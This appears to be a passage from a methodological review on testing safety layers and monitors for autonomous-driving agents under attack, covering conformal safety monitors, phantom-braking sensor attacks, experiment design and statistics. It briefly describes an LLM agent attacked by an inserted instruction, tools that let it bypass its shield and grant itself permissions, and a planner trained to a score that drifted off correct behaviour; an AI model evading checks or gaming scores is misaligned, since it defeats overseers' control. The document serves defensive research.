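*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tested a safety filter for adaptive cruise control over 180 simulated drives, with 90,000 steps in all. The filter fell back on emergency braking in 1,224 steps, and in 812 of those (66%) even emergency braking did not satisfy the safety constraint, so the filter may have acted too late. However, a violated constraint does not necessarily mean a crash, and a few long episodes could account for most of the 812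 steps.

### A monitor that misses less and raises more false alarms

A test of two vision-language models as safety monitors clearly shows the trade-off between missed and needless interventions. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave each model a front-camera image from CARLA with the driving model's planned path drawn on it, and asked whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds led to a collision. The paths came from SimLingo, which was driving without any attack.

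The raw alarms caught only 4.6% of unsafe frames with one model, Qwen, and 39.1% with the other, Cosmos. The researchers then corrected them with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets an alarm threshold from examples with known outcomes. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. For each of n examples known to be unsafe, compute a score of 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the path is unsafe.
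2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the acceptable share of misses.
3. Raise an alarm for any new path whose score is at or below the threshold.

With α = 0.1 and 856 unsafe examples, the threshold is the 772nd score. If new frames are statistically like the examples, the monitor will catch at least 90% of the unsafe ones on average. Marques and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the model's internal state to estimate p, and adjusted the threshold to favour examples from similar scenes.

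The test set had 2,489 unsafe and 12,832 safe frames. The last column below follows from those numbers.

| Monitor | Unsafe frames caught | Safe frames with a false alarm | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, raw | 4.6% | 0.3% | about 25% |
| Qwen, corrected | 89.6% | 51.8% | 75% |
| Cosmos, raw | 39.1% | 1.9% | 20% |
| Cosmos, corrected | 88.4% | 44.5% | 72% |

With Qwen, the correction raised the number of alarms almost sixtyfold on the same frames, from about 150 to nearly 8,900. In an attack study, a reader who saw only the alarm count might mistake such an increase for the effect of a very strong attack.

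The corrected monitor came close to its 90% target, although neighbouring video frames resemble each other, which violates an assumption behind the guarantee. But if every alarm triggered the brakes, the car would brake in about half of all safe frames. In ordinary driving, a larger share of the alarms would be false because unsafe frames would be rarer. These scenarios were chosen to be difficult, and 16% of their frames were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, about 98% of the corrected Qwen monitor's alarms would be false.

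Marques and colleagues did not connect the monitor to the brakes, so these are alarm rates, not intervention rates. Some of the "unsafe" frames would have been harmless in a real drive, since SimLingo replans long before 2.5 seconds have passed.

### Attacks that aim at the brakes

Some attackers aim to cause a needless stop. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) placed a false obstacle in the lidar data of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The obstacle brought the car from 43 km/h to a standstill within one second, and in another test it kept a car waiting at a traffic light. Stopping that fast would require a deceleration of about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The braking test replayed recorded sensor data, so the figure describes Apollo's decision and not how a real car would have moved.

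RoboTack, an attack on Apollo's camera images, caused both needless and late braking. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, report that it forced emergency braking in 640 of 851 simulated runs (75.2%), a total that combines two kinds of attack.

| What the attack made Apollo perceive | Runs | Emergency braking | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car or pedestrian beside the lane moves into it | 283 | 246 | None |
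| A car or pedestrian in the car's path leaves it or disappears | 568 | 394 | 299 |

The 246 braking events in the upper row were needless because nothing was in the way. In the lower row, Apollo tried to brake in every run that ended in a crash, so 299 of the 394 events came too late or were too weak. The other 95 may have prevented crashes, but we can't be sure, because Jha and colleagues did no runs with emergency braking off, and in the pedestrian scenario the car braked even without an attack. So at most 15% of the emergency braking events were useful. A "crash" here also includes some very close stops, because the simulator halted at distances under 4 metres and the researchers set their crash limit to match.

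In the paper's main comparison, RoboTack caused 33 times more emergency braking than random attacks run in a different traffic scenario. When a version of RoboTack with random timing was run in the same scenarios as the full attack, it forced emergency braking in 27.0% of runs, and the full attack did so 2.8 times as often. Timing had a far larger effect on crashes, which rose from 29 with random timing to 299 with the full attack.

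Later work used ordinary objects instead of altered sensor data. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) found nine weaknesses in three planners from Apollo and Autoware that let harmless-looking objects make the car stop or give up a manoeuvre. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used roadside mirrors to make a real car running Autoware detect a vehicle that wasn't there. Depending on the mirror's angle, the car braked suddenly at the last moment or stopped early for no visible reason.

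One attack can also cause both needless and late braking. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) falsified data that cars share with each other. In CARLA, the attacked car braked on 9 of 12 clear roads and lost 52% of its speed within a second on average. When the falsified data instead placed a real stopped vehicle outside the lane, the car braked late in 4 of 10 cases.

An intervention log would leave out many of these stops because no safety layer caused them. In the mirror tests, Autoware's own planner stopped the car. The patches that stopped TCP, NEAT and Rails also did so without a safety layer overriding the agent. Testers need to log every unexplained stop, whichever component caused it.

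### Rear-end collisions

Even a very short stop can cause a crash. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) reproduced the mirror attack in CARLA with Autoware driving. The car stopped in all 20 attacked runs and in none of the runs without the false reflection. At the mirror angle they examined most closely, it stood still for a median of 0.88 seconds. When they added a following car that reacted after 1.75 seconds, it hit the car ahead in all five attacked runs and in none of the 14 others.

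Those five runs differed only in the software's start-up timing, so they are close to five repeats of one event. They show that such a crash can happen, but not how often it would in varied traffic. The car was also turning slowly (its lowest speed without an attack was about 2 m/s), so the impacts were probably mild.

At higher speeds, the size of the correction can determine whether the following car crashes. Suppose two cars travel at 10 m/s, 12 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the front car brakes needlessly at 8 m/s², it stops after 6.25 metres, and the car behind hits it at about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h). If the front car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, the cars stay at least about 8 metres apart.

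A 12-metre gap at that speed is a headway of 1.2 seconds. Ganiuly and colleagues found that headway fell below this value right after false emergency braking in 38.7% of affected highway runs. In most cases of false braking, the phantom obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

A rear-end crash may not show up in the results even if the simulator includes following traffic. The PDM score counts only collisions that the tested car causes, and under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for keeping a safe gap. An attack could therefore force a stop that leads to an injury without the attacked car being at fault by either standard.

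Preventing needless stops also has a drawback. The defence that Bouferroum and colleagues propose removes mirror reflections from the lidar data, and the car never stopped for a phantom obstacle when using it. But the defence holds back suspicious measurements for up to about 0.73 seconds, so if they come from a real obstacle, the planner receives them that much later. A car at 20 km/h travels 4.1 metres in 0.73 seconds.

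### Blocked traffic and stranded cars

How much a stop delays other traffic depends mainly on how long it lasts. If one car arrives every six seconds and can't get past, a 60-second stop holds up about ten cars, for a combined wait of about 300 seconds. A two-minute stop holds up twice as many cars for twice as long on average, for a combined wait of about 1,200 seconds. Each of these stops counts as one episode, and so does the 0.88-second halt in the mirror test.

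Stranded cars are already a problem without any attack. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that driverless Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the holiday. An attacker who could stop many cars at once might cause similar disruption without causing a collision.

Simulation studies often end before such harm could appear. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their CARLA tests of Synergistic Simplex, where each run ended once emergency braking had stopped the car. With the obstacle in the neighbouring lane, the car finished all ten runs without a safety layer, one with the basic backup and seven with the version that used lane detection. The other runs ended in needless stops, so they don't show whether the car would have moved off after a second or stayed there until someone retrieved it. There was no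 other traffic, so a rear-end crash was also impossible.

The average driving times also leave out these stops because they include only runs that finished. Those runs took about 15 seconds with either version of the safety layer and 10.5 seconds without one. In a separate nuPlan test, where the planner could choose a new path after the safety layer's warning, the car finished 29 of 39 runs. This is better evidence that a car can continue safely, but only when the planner changes lanes before the emergency brake has to act.

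## How to design the test and report residual harm

To separate the harm an attack adds from the harm a safety layer removes, a study needs runs with and without the attack, each with the layer on and off. Most of the studies described so far lack at least one of these four sets of runs. For example, Chen and colleagues tested openpilot without an attack only when its safety layers were off, and Srinivasan and colleagues never switched off the emergency brake in *DURA-CPS*. These tests have no agreed format, so the design and reporting table below are proposals, although most of their parts come from published studies.

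### The four conditions

Suppose a tester runs an agent on the same 200 routes in each condition and counts the runs with a collision. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Layer off | Layer on |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 of 200 (5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Attack | 90 of 200 (45%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

These four results answer several different questions.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
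|---|---|---|
| How often does the car crash under attack with the layer working? | 30 / 200 | 15% |
| How much of that does the attack add? | 15 − 2 | 13 points |
| How much does the attack add without the layer? | 45 − 5 | 40 points |
| What share of the attack's added collisions does the layer remove? | (40 − 13) / 40 | 67.5% |
| How much does the layer help in ordinary driving? | 5 − 2 | 3 points |

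The 15% is the residual harm, and it matters most to passengers and regulators because a crash is just as bad whether or not the attack caused it. Someone comparing two attacks on the protected car needs the 13 points, which exclude the agent's ordinary crashes. An engineer choosing between two layers may prefer the 67.5%, but that figure doesn't show how many crashes remain. A layer could remove 67.5% of the crashes an attack adds, and the car could still crash in a third of its runs.

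A simpler calculation compares only the two attacked conditions. Collisions fall from 45% to 15%, a reduction of 67%, which is almost the same as 67.5%. But the two figures can differ widely. Suppose another agent crashes in 30% of ordinary runs with its layer off and 5% with it on, and in 45% and 20% of attacked runs. The simpler calculation gives a reduction of 56%. Yet the attack adds 15 points either way, so the layer prevents only crashes unrelated to the attack and none of those the attack adds.

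### Matching the runs

If all four conditions use the same routes, weather, traffic and random seeds, the tester can compare individual runs as well as totals. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) compares driving models this way, using the same routes and seeds for each model and statistical tests on the matched runs.

In the example, the layer lowers the number of attacked runs with a collision by 60. The matched runs might show that 63 routes had a collision only with the layer off, 3 only with it on, 27 in both conditions and 107 in neither. The 3 routes with a collision only when the layer was on are worth examining, because the layer may have caused those collisions.

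They may also be due to chance, because a fixed seed doesn't make CARLA repeat itself exactly. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA's pedestrians move randomly even with the same seed. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) also report in *Beyond Infraction Scores* that a fixed traffic seed does not reproduce a run. According to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA may give different results when repeated, partly because of bugs and the rendering engine.

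The tester can measure this noise by running one condition twice with identical settings. *Language2Drive* (2026), a test of how well driving models follow instructions, includes two repeats of each scene with the instruction unchanged. If 12 of 200 routes switch between "collision" and "no collision" across identical runs, three new crashes with the layer on are no evidence against the layer. Repeating each route several times in every condition and comparing crash rates route by route would give a clearer answer.

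Three details of the set-up can spoil the comparison even when the seeds match:

- The attack should start at a place, not at a time. Once the layer brakes, the car reaches every later point on the route later than it did with the layer off. An attack that starts after 20 seconds would then affect a different stretch of road.
- "Off" should mean that the layer still calculates its commands but the car ignores them. The log then shows when the layer would have acted, and both conditions use the same computing time.
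- No other component should do the layer's work. Bench2Drive's default controller, which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found replacing models' steering, would still be active in a run labelled "layer off".

### When the agent fails without an attack

Without an attack, openpilot crashed in 10 of the 20 runs in which the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop, and in 2 of the 100 runs in the other five scenarios. With the attack and no safety layers, every run ended in an accident. The attack therefore raised the accident rate by 98 percentage points in the other five scenarios but by only 50, the most possible, in the sudden-stop scenario. A reader who saw only the attacked runs would conclude that the attack was equally harmful in all six scenarios.

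The missing benign runs with the layers on also limit what the study can show. When the attack falsified the path's curvature, 59% of runs ended in an accident with emergency braking on independent data as the only layer. The attack added between 49 of those percentage points, if the braking would have prevented none of the accidents that happen without an attack, and all 59, if it would have prevented every one. The braking therefore removed between 34 and 45% of the accidents the attack added, assuming it caused none of its own in ordinary driving.

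A weak agent makes the comparison even harder. *GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard for driving agents that use language models. The guard checks the model's proposed action against rules about nearby road users. If the action breaks a rule, the guard adds a warning to the model's instructions and asks it again. In a closed-loop CARLA test without an attack, the agent successfully completed 8.46% of routes without the guard and 12.32% with it. This is a gain of 3.86 percentage points, which the paper presents as a 45.6% improvement, and about 88% of routes still failed with the guard.

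Such an agent is poorly suited to an attack test. An attack that made every route fail would add 8.46 points of failure without the guard and 12.32 points with it. By the calculation in the table above, the guard would appear to make the attack 46% more harmful, but only because the unattacked agent succeeds on more routes with the guard than without it.

The same paper also reports results for all four conditions from a test in which the agent answered questions about recorded traffic accidents instead of driving. GPT-4o judged whether its answers would lead to a crash. One of the three attacks was CoA.

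| Estimated accident rate | Guard off | Guard on |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.1% | 35.6% |
| CoA attack | 83.1% | 50.6% |

Under attack, the guard lowers the estimated accident rate by 39%. But the attack adds 19 percentage points to the rate without the guard and 15 with it, so the guard removes only about a fifth of the attack's effect. Most of the guard's benefit also appears when there is no attack. These figures need some caution. The paper also covers three rival guards, and in all 15 of its combinations of attack and guard setting, the attacked rate differs from the benign rate by an exact whole number of percentage points. Independent measurements would almost never do that, and the paper doesn't explain it.

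One remedy is to test attacks only where the agent normally drives well. Wong and colleagues chose two places that all three of their agents passed without an infraction. But selecting routes this way can make an attack look more harmful than it is. Suppose an agent crashes in 20% of runs on every route, and the tester keeps only the routes where it didn't crash in one benign run. Under a harmless attack, the agent would still crash in 20% of runs on those routes, and the attack would seem to have added 20 percentage points to the 0% crash rate in the selection runs. The tester can avoid this mistake by measuring the baseline in new benign runs on the selected routes.

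Choosing only easy routes also leaves out the situations where an attack may do the most damage. To get around this problem, Bulat and colleagues vary one factor in small steps, such as the width of the gap between two parked cars, and estimate the point at which an agent's behaviour changes in half of the runs. A tester could vary the car's approach speed in the same way. If half of the attacked runs ended in a crash at 9 m/s with the safety layer off, but only at 14 m/s with it on, that difference would depend much less on which speeds the tester chose.

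Some crashes are unavoidable, and the tester may want to exclude them. Checking whether a rule-based reference driver also crashes isn't a reliable way to identify them. In every run of one scenario, Bulat and colleagues' reference driver hit a vending machine that stuck out into the lane, even though there was always enough room to pass. They therefore measured the free space directly.

### How certain the results are

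A crash rate from a limited number of runs needs a confidence interval, which gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and rare events. For an observed share p in n independent runs, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If there were no collisions at all, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²).

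| Independent runs without a collision | Upper limit of the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 28% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 120 | 3.1% |
| 200 | 1.9% |
| 400 | 1.0% |

(The 26% given earlier for ten stop-sign runs is a one-sided limit, which is slightly lower.)

A good example of reporting such intervals comes from outside driving. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model agent that plans casualty evacuations. A shield checked each action before the agent could carry it out. The attack inserted a malicious instruction. Each of the four conditions had 12 runs.

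| Runs that reached a prohibited state | Shield off | Shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Attack | 6 of 12 (25.4–74.6%) | 0 of 12 (0–24.2%) |

The shield's effect under attack is fairly clear. The attacked agent reached a prohibited state six times without the shield and never with it, a split that would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The attack's effect is less certain. Without the shield, the agent reached a prohibited state once when it was not attacked, compared with six times when it was, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance 7% of the time. Kekatos and colleagues say that 12 runs are too few to separate these two rates with confidence.

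The shield also interfered more in benign runs than in attacked ones, refusing an average of 4.6 actions per run without the attack and 2.4 with it. In a separate check, randomly generated benign cases exposed a fault that the hand-written attacks had missed. The shield refused a legitimate action in all 33 cases that included that action.

In the invented driving example, the Wilson interval for the 15% residual harm runs from 10.7% to 20.6%. The 13 points that the attack adds could be between about 8 and 19. The 67.5% figure could be between about 50% and 80%, a wide range because its calculation combines the errors of all four conditions. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a layer with 15% residual collisions and one with 10% would require about 680 independent runs of each.

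### Repeats and independent runs

All of these intervals assume independent runs, but simulation studies often repeat the same few situations, as the openpilot study did with its ten repeats of 12 settings (six scenarios, each with two starting distances). If there are m repeats of each setting and ρ measures how similar their results are, the n runs contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

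independent ones. If the repeats are unrelated, ρ is 0 and all 120 runs count. If every repeat of a setting ends the same way, ρ is 1 and there are effectively only 12 runs.

Emergency braking with independent data had no accidents in its 120 runs with a falsified distance. The upper limit on the true accident rate is 3.1% if those runs are independent, about 15% if ρ is 0.5, and 24% if ρ is 1. The benign runs suggest that ρ may be high. Chen and colleagues report that openpilot crashed mainly when the car ahead braked on a curve, and the starting distance affected whether the cars met on a curve or a straight. The ten benign crashes in the sudden-stop scenario could therefore be ten repeats of one starting distance.

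A cluster bootstrap takes such similarities into account. The tester draws 200 routes at random from the original 200, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all four conditions of each selected route together. The tester then recalculates the result, repeats the draw a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Language2Drive* keeps the matched conditions of each scene together in this way. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) resamples whole driving logs as well as single scenes. The method fails when there are no collisions, because every draw also has none and the interval runs from zero to zero. In that case, a Wilson interval based on the number of different settings is a cautious alternative.

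What counts as independent also depends on the claim. Two hundred runs with one printed patch measure how dangerous that patch is, but a claim about the method that produced it needs several patches, each made from scratch. Likewise, a claim about a training method needs several trained models. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) tests each trained model on 60 drives per town but bases its confidence intervals on the number of separately trained models. *MOVER* (2026) compares two methods over three training runs, each tested on 220 routes. With only three training runs, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96, however many routes are tested.

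Similar test suites don't count as separate evidence either. Kekatos and colleagues got identical results for evacuation and supply planning, but they did not combine them because they had deliberately built the second set of attacks to mirror the first.

### A table for reporting the results

The proposed table has one column for each condition. Its entries continue the invented example of 200 routes, each 500 metres long with two traffic lights.

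| | No attack, layer off | No attack, layer on | Attack, layer off | Attack, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 10 | 4 | 90 | 30 |
| Car hit a vehicle | 6 | 1 | 70 | 12 |
| Car hit a pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Car hit an object | 2 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Median impact speed | 5 m/s | 3 m/s | 9 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Red lights run, of lights reached | 4 of 400 | 4 of 396 | 12 of 300 | 13 of 325 |
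| Runs with a near miss but no collision | 8 | 11 | 14 | 52 |
| Interventions per km | (0.3) | 0.3 | (2.9) | 3.4 |
| Routes completed | 188 | 187 | 104 | 121 |
| Layer's input | Radar | Radar | Radar | Radar |
| Did the attacker know of the layer? | – | – | No | No |

(Interventions in brackets are those the layer would have made if the car had obeyed it.)

The safety layer prevents most collisions under attack, and those that remain are less severe. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a crash at 4 m/s has about a fifth of the energy of one at 9 m/s. However, rear-end collisions increase from 2 to 8, probably because of the layer's braking. With the layer on, at least 49 attacked runs had no collision but didn't finish the route, so the car must have stopped or timed out.

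Rule violations should be reported per opportunity because a car that crashes early reaches fewer lights. In the example, the number of red lights run under attack rises from 12 to 13 when the layer is on, but the car runs 4% of the red lights it reaches in both conditions. The count rises only because the car gets far enough to reach more red lights. Lane departures could similarly be reported per kilometre driven.

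A near miss needs a stated threshold that is not too easy to meet, such as a time to collision below one second. For successful attacks on Alpamayo 1's planned path, Teymoorianfard and colleagues counted near encounters in about 66% of samples with the attack and about 61% of the same samples without it. A measure that flags most ordinary driving can show only a small part of an attack's effect. Teymoorianfard and colleagues also recommend stating the success threshold and how many tries the attacker had.

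A test report should state what counts as one intervention and when it ends, as the braking example in the previous section showed. The entry for the layer's input should name the actual data source. "Lidar" is not precise enough if the layer reads exact positions from the simulator.

Reports should also include lost runs. *MOVER* lists software failures separately from driving infractions and notes that one route can appear under several infractions. In the openpilot condition that seems to be missing ten of its 120 runs, 58 of the remaining 110 (52.7%) had accidents. Depending on how the missing runs would have ended, the accident rate for all 120 could be anywhere from 48.3% to 56.7%, a range wider than many of the differences between safety layers in the study.

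### One combined score or separate columns

Methods are easier to rank by a single score than by twelve rows of results, and a single score makes it harder for researchers to emphasise whichever row makes their method look best. The more outcomes a tester compares, the more likely at least one will look significant by chance. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* uses the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

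Existing combined scores often rank agents in the wrong order. Bulat and colleagues blocked a road with two parked cars, so the right decision was to stop. SimLingo made contact with the cars in all 12 runs and had an average CARLA driving score of 52.2. Three agents that stopped every time averaged 37.8 to 40.6. Another agent, BridgeDrive, also made contact in every run but averaged 36.1, so the score in this test did not indicate whether an agent had stopped.

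The PDM score can also miss driving against traffic. Zhu and colleagues shifted planned paths sideways so that the car drove against traffic for an average of 8.8 metres. They compared 42 of these paths with correct ones that had almost the same progress and the same safety results. The average score differed by only 0.00002. An attack that pushed a car into an empty oncoming lane could therefore leave the PDM score unchanged.

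Ranking by a single score also encourages developers to train for it. When ReCogDrive-2B's developers used the PDM score as a training reward, the planner's score rose from 0.863 to 0.905. Zhu and colleagues found that the planner then kept to the correct driving direction slightly less often, and that the average peak acceleration in its plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s².

A better combined score could follow the "decision accuracy" proposed by Bulat and colleagues, which averages how often the agent passes cleanly when there is room and how often it stops when there isn't. An agent that always stops gets only 0.5. For safety layers, the score would average the share of dangerous runs without a collision and the share of harmless runs without a needless stop. But it would still count a collision that scratches a bumper the same as one that kills a pedestrian.

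The separate rows should therefore be the main result. The tester can prevent selective reporting by naming one primary outcome before the runs begin. For residual harm, the natural choice is the share of attacked runs with a collision while the layer is on. Progress must be reported alongside it, since a layer can prevent more crashes by stopping more often. In the question-answering test of GuardAD, a version that forced a cautious action such as stopping lowered the estimated accident rate to 28.7%, compared with 35.6% for the full guard. But its score for answering the driving questions was 38.2, below both the full guard (52.2) and the unguarded model (42.4).

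### Layer off as a worst case

Many researchers test without safety layers and treat the result as a worst case. Such runs are worth including because they isolate the model's weakness, don't depend on the tester's choice of layer, and show what could happen if the layer failed. Crashes are also more frequent with the layer off, so comparing two attacks takes fewer runs.

An attack can do more harm with a safety layer on than off, since the layer can brake for a phantom obstacle and cause a rear-end crash. Layers can also make each other less effective, as seemed to happen with the simulated driver and the command check in the openpilot tests.

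In a more realistic worst case, the layer stays on and the attacker designs the attack around it. The tester would report two results under attack with the layer on. One would use exactly the same attack as the layer-off runs, which isolates the layer's effect. The other would use an attack adapted to the layer, which measures how well the layer protects against an informed attacker. If collisions rose from 15% with the original attack to 35% with the adapted one, much of the layer's apparent benefit would have depended on the attacker not knowing about it.

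When Kekatos and colleagues tried to get around their own shield, they found that three of the agent's tools could put a confidential record in a prohibited place without going through the relevant check. The agent could also grant itself a permission that only someone else should have been able to give. Their planned attacks had revealed neither fault. They acknowledge that attacks researchers design against their own rules tend to make those rules look good.

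A shared test would reduce that problem. Wong and colleagues recommend a public leaderboard for attacks on driving agents in CARLA, where some teams would submit stronger attacks and others more robust agents, all under the same conditions. Their proposal does not specify runs with safety layers on and off, but it could easily include the four conditions. The organisers would also need to publish the log of every run, so that others could recalculate the results when a scoring formula changes. When CARLA's leaderboard moved to a new website in 2025, the records of the agents' past performance disappeared.
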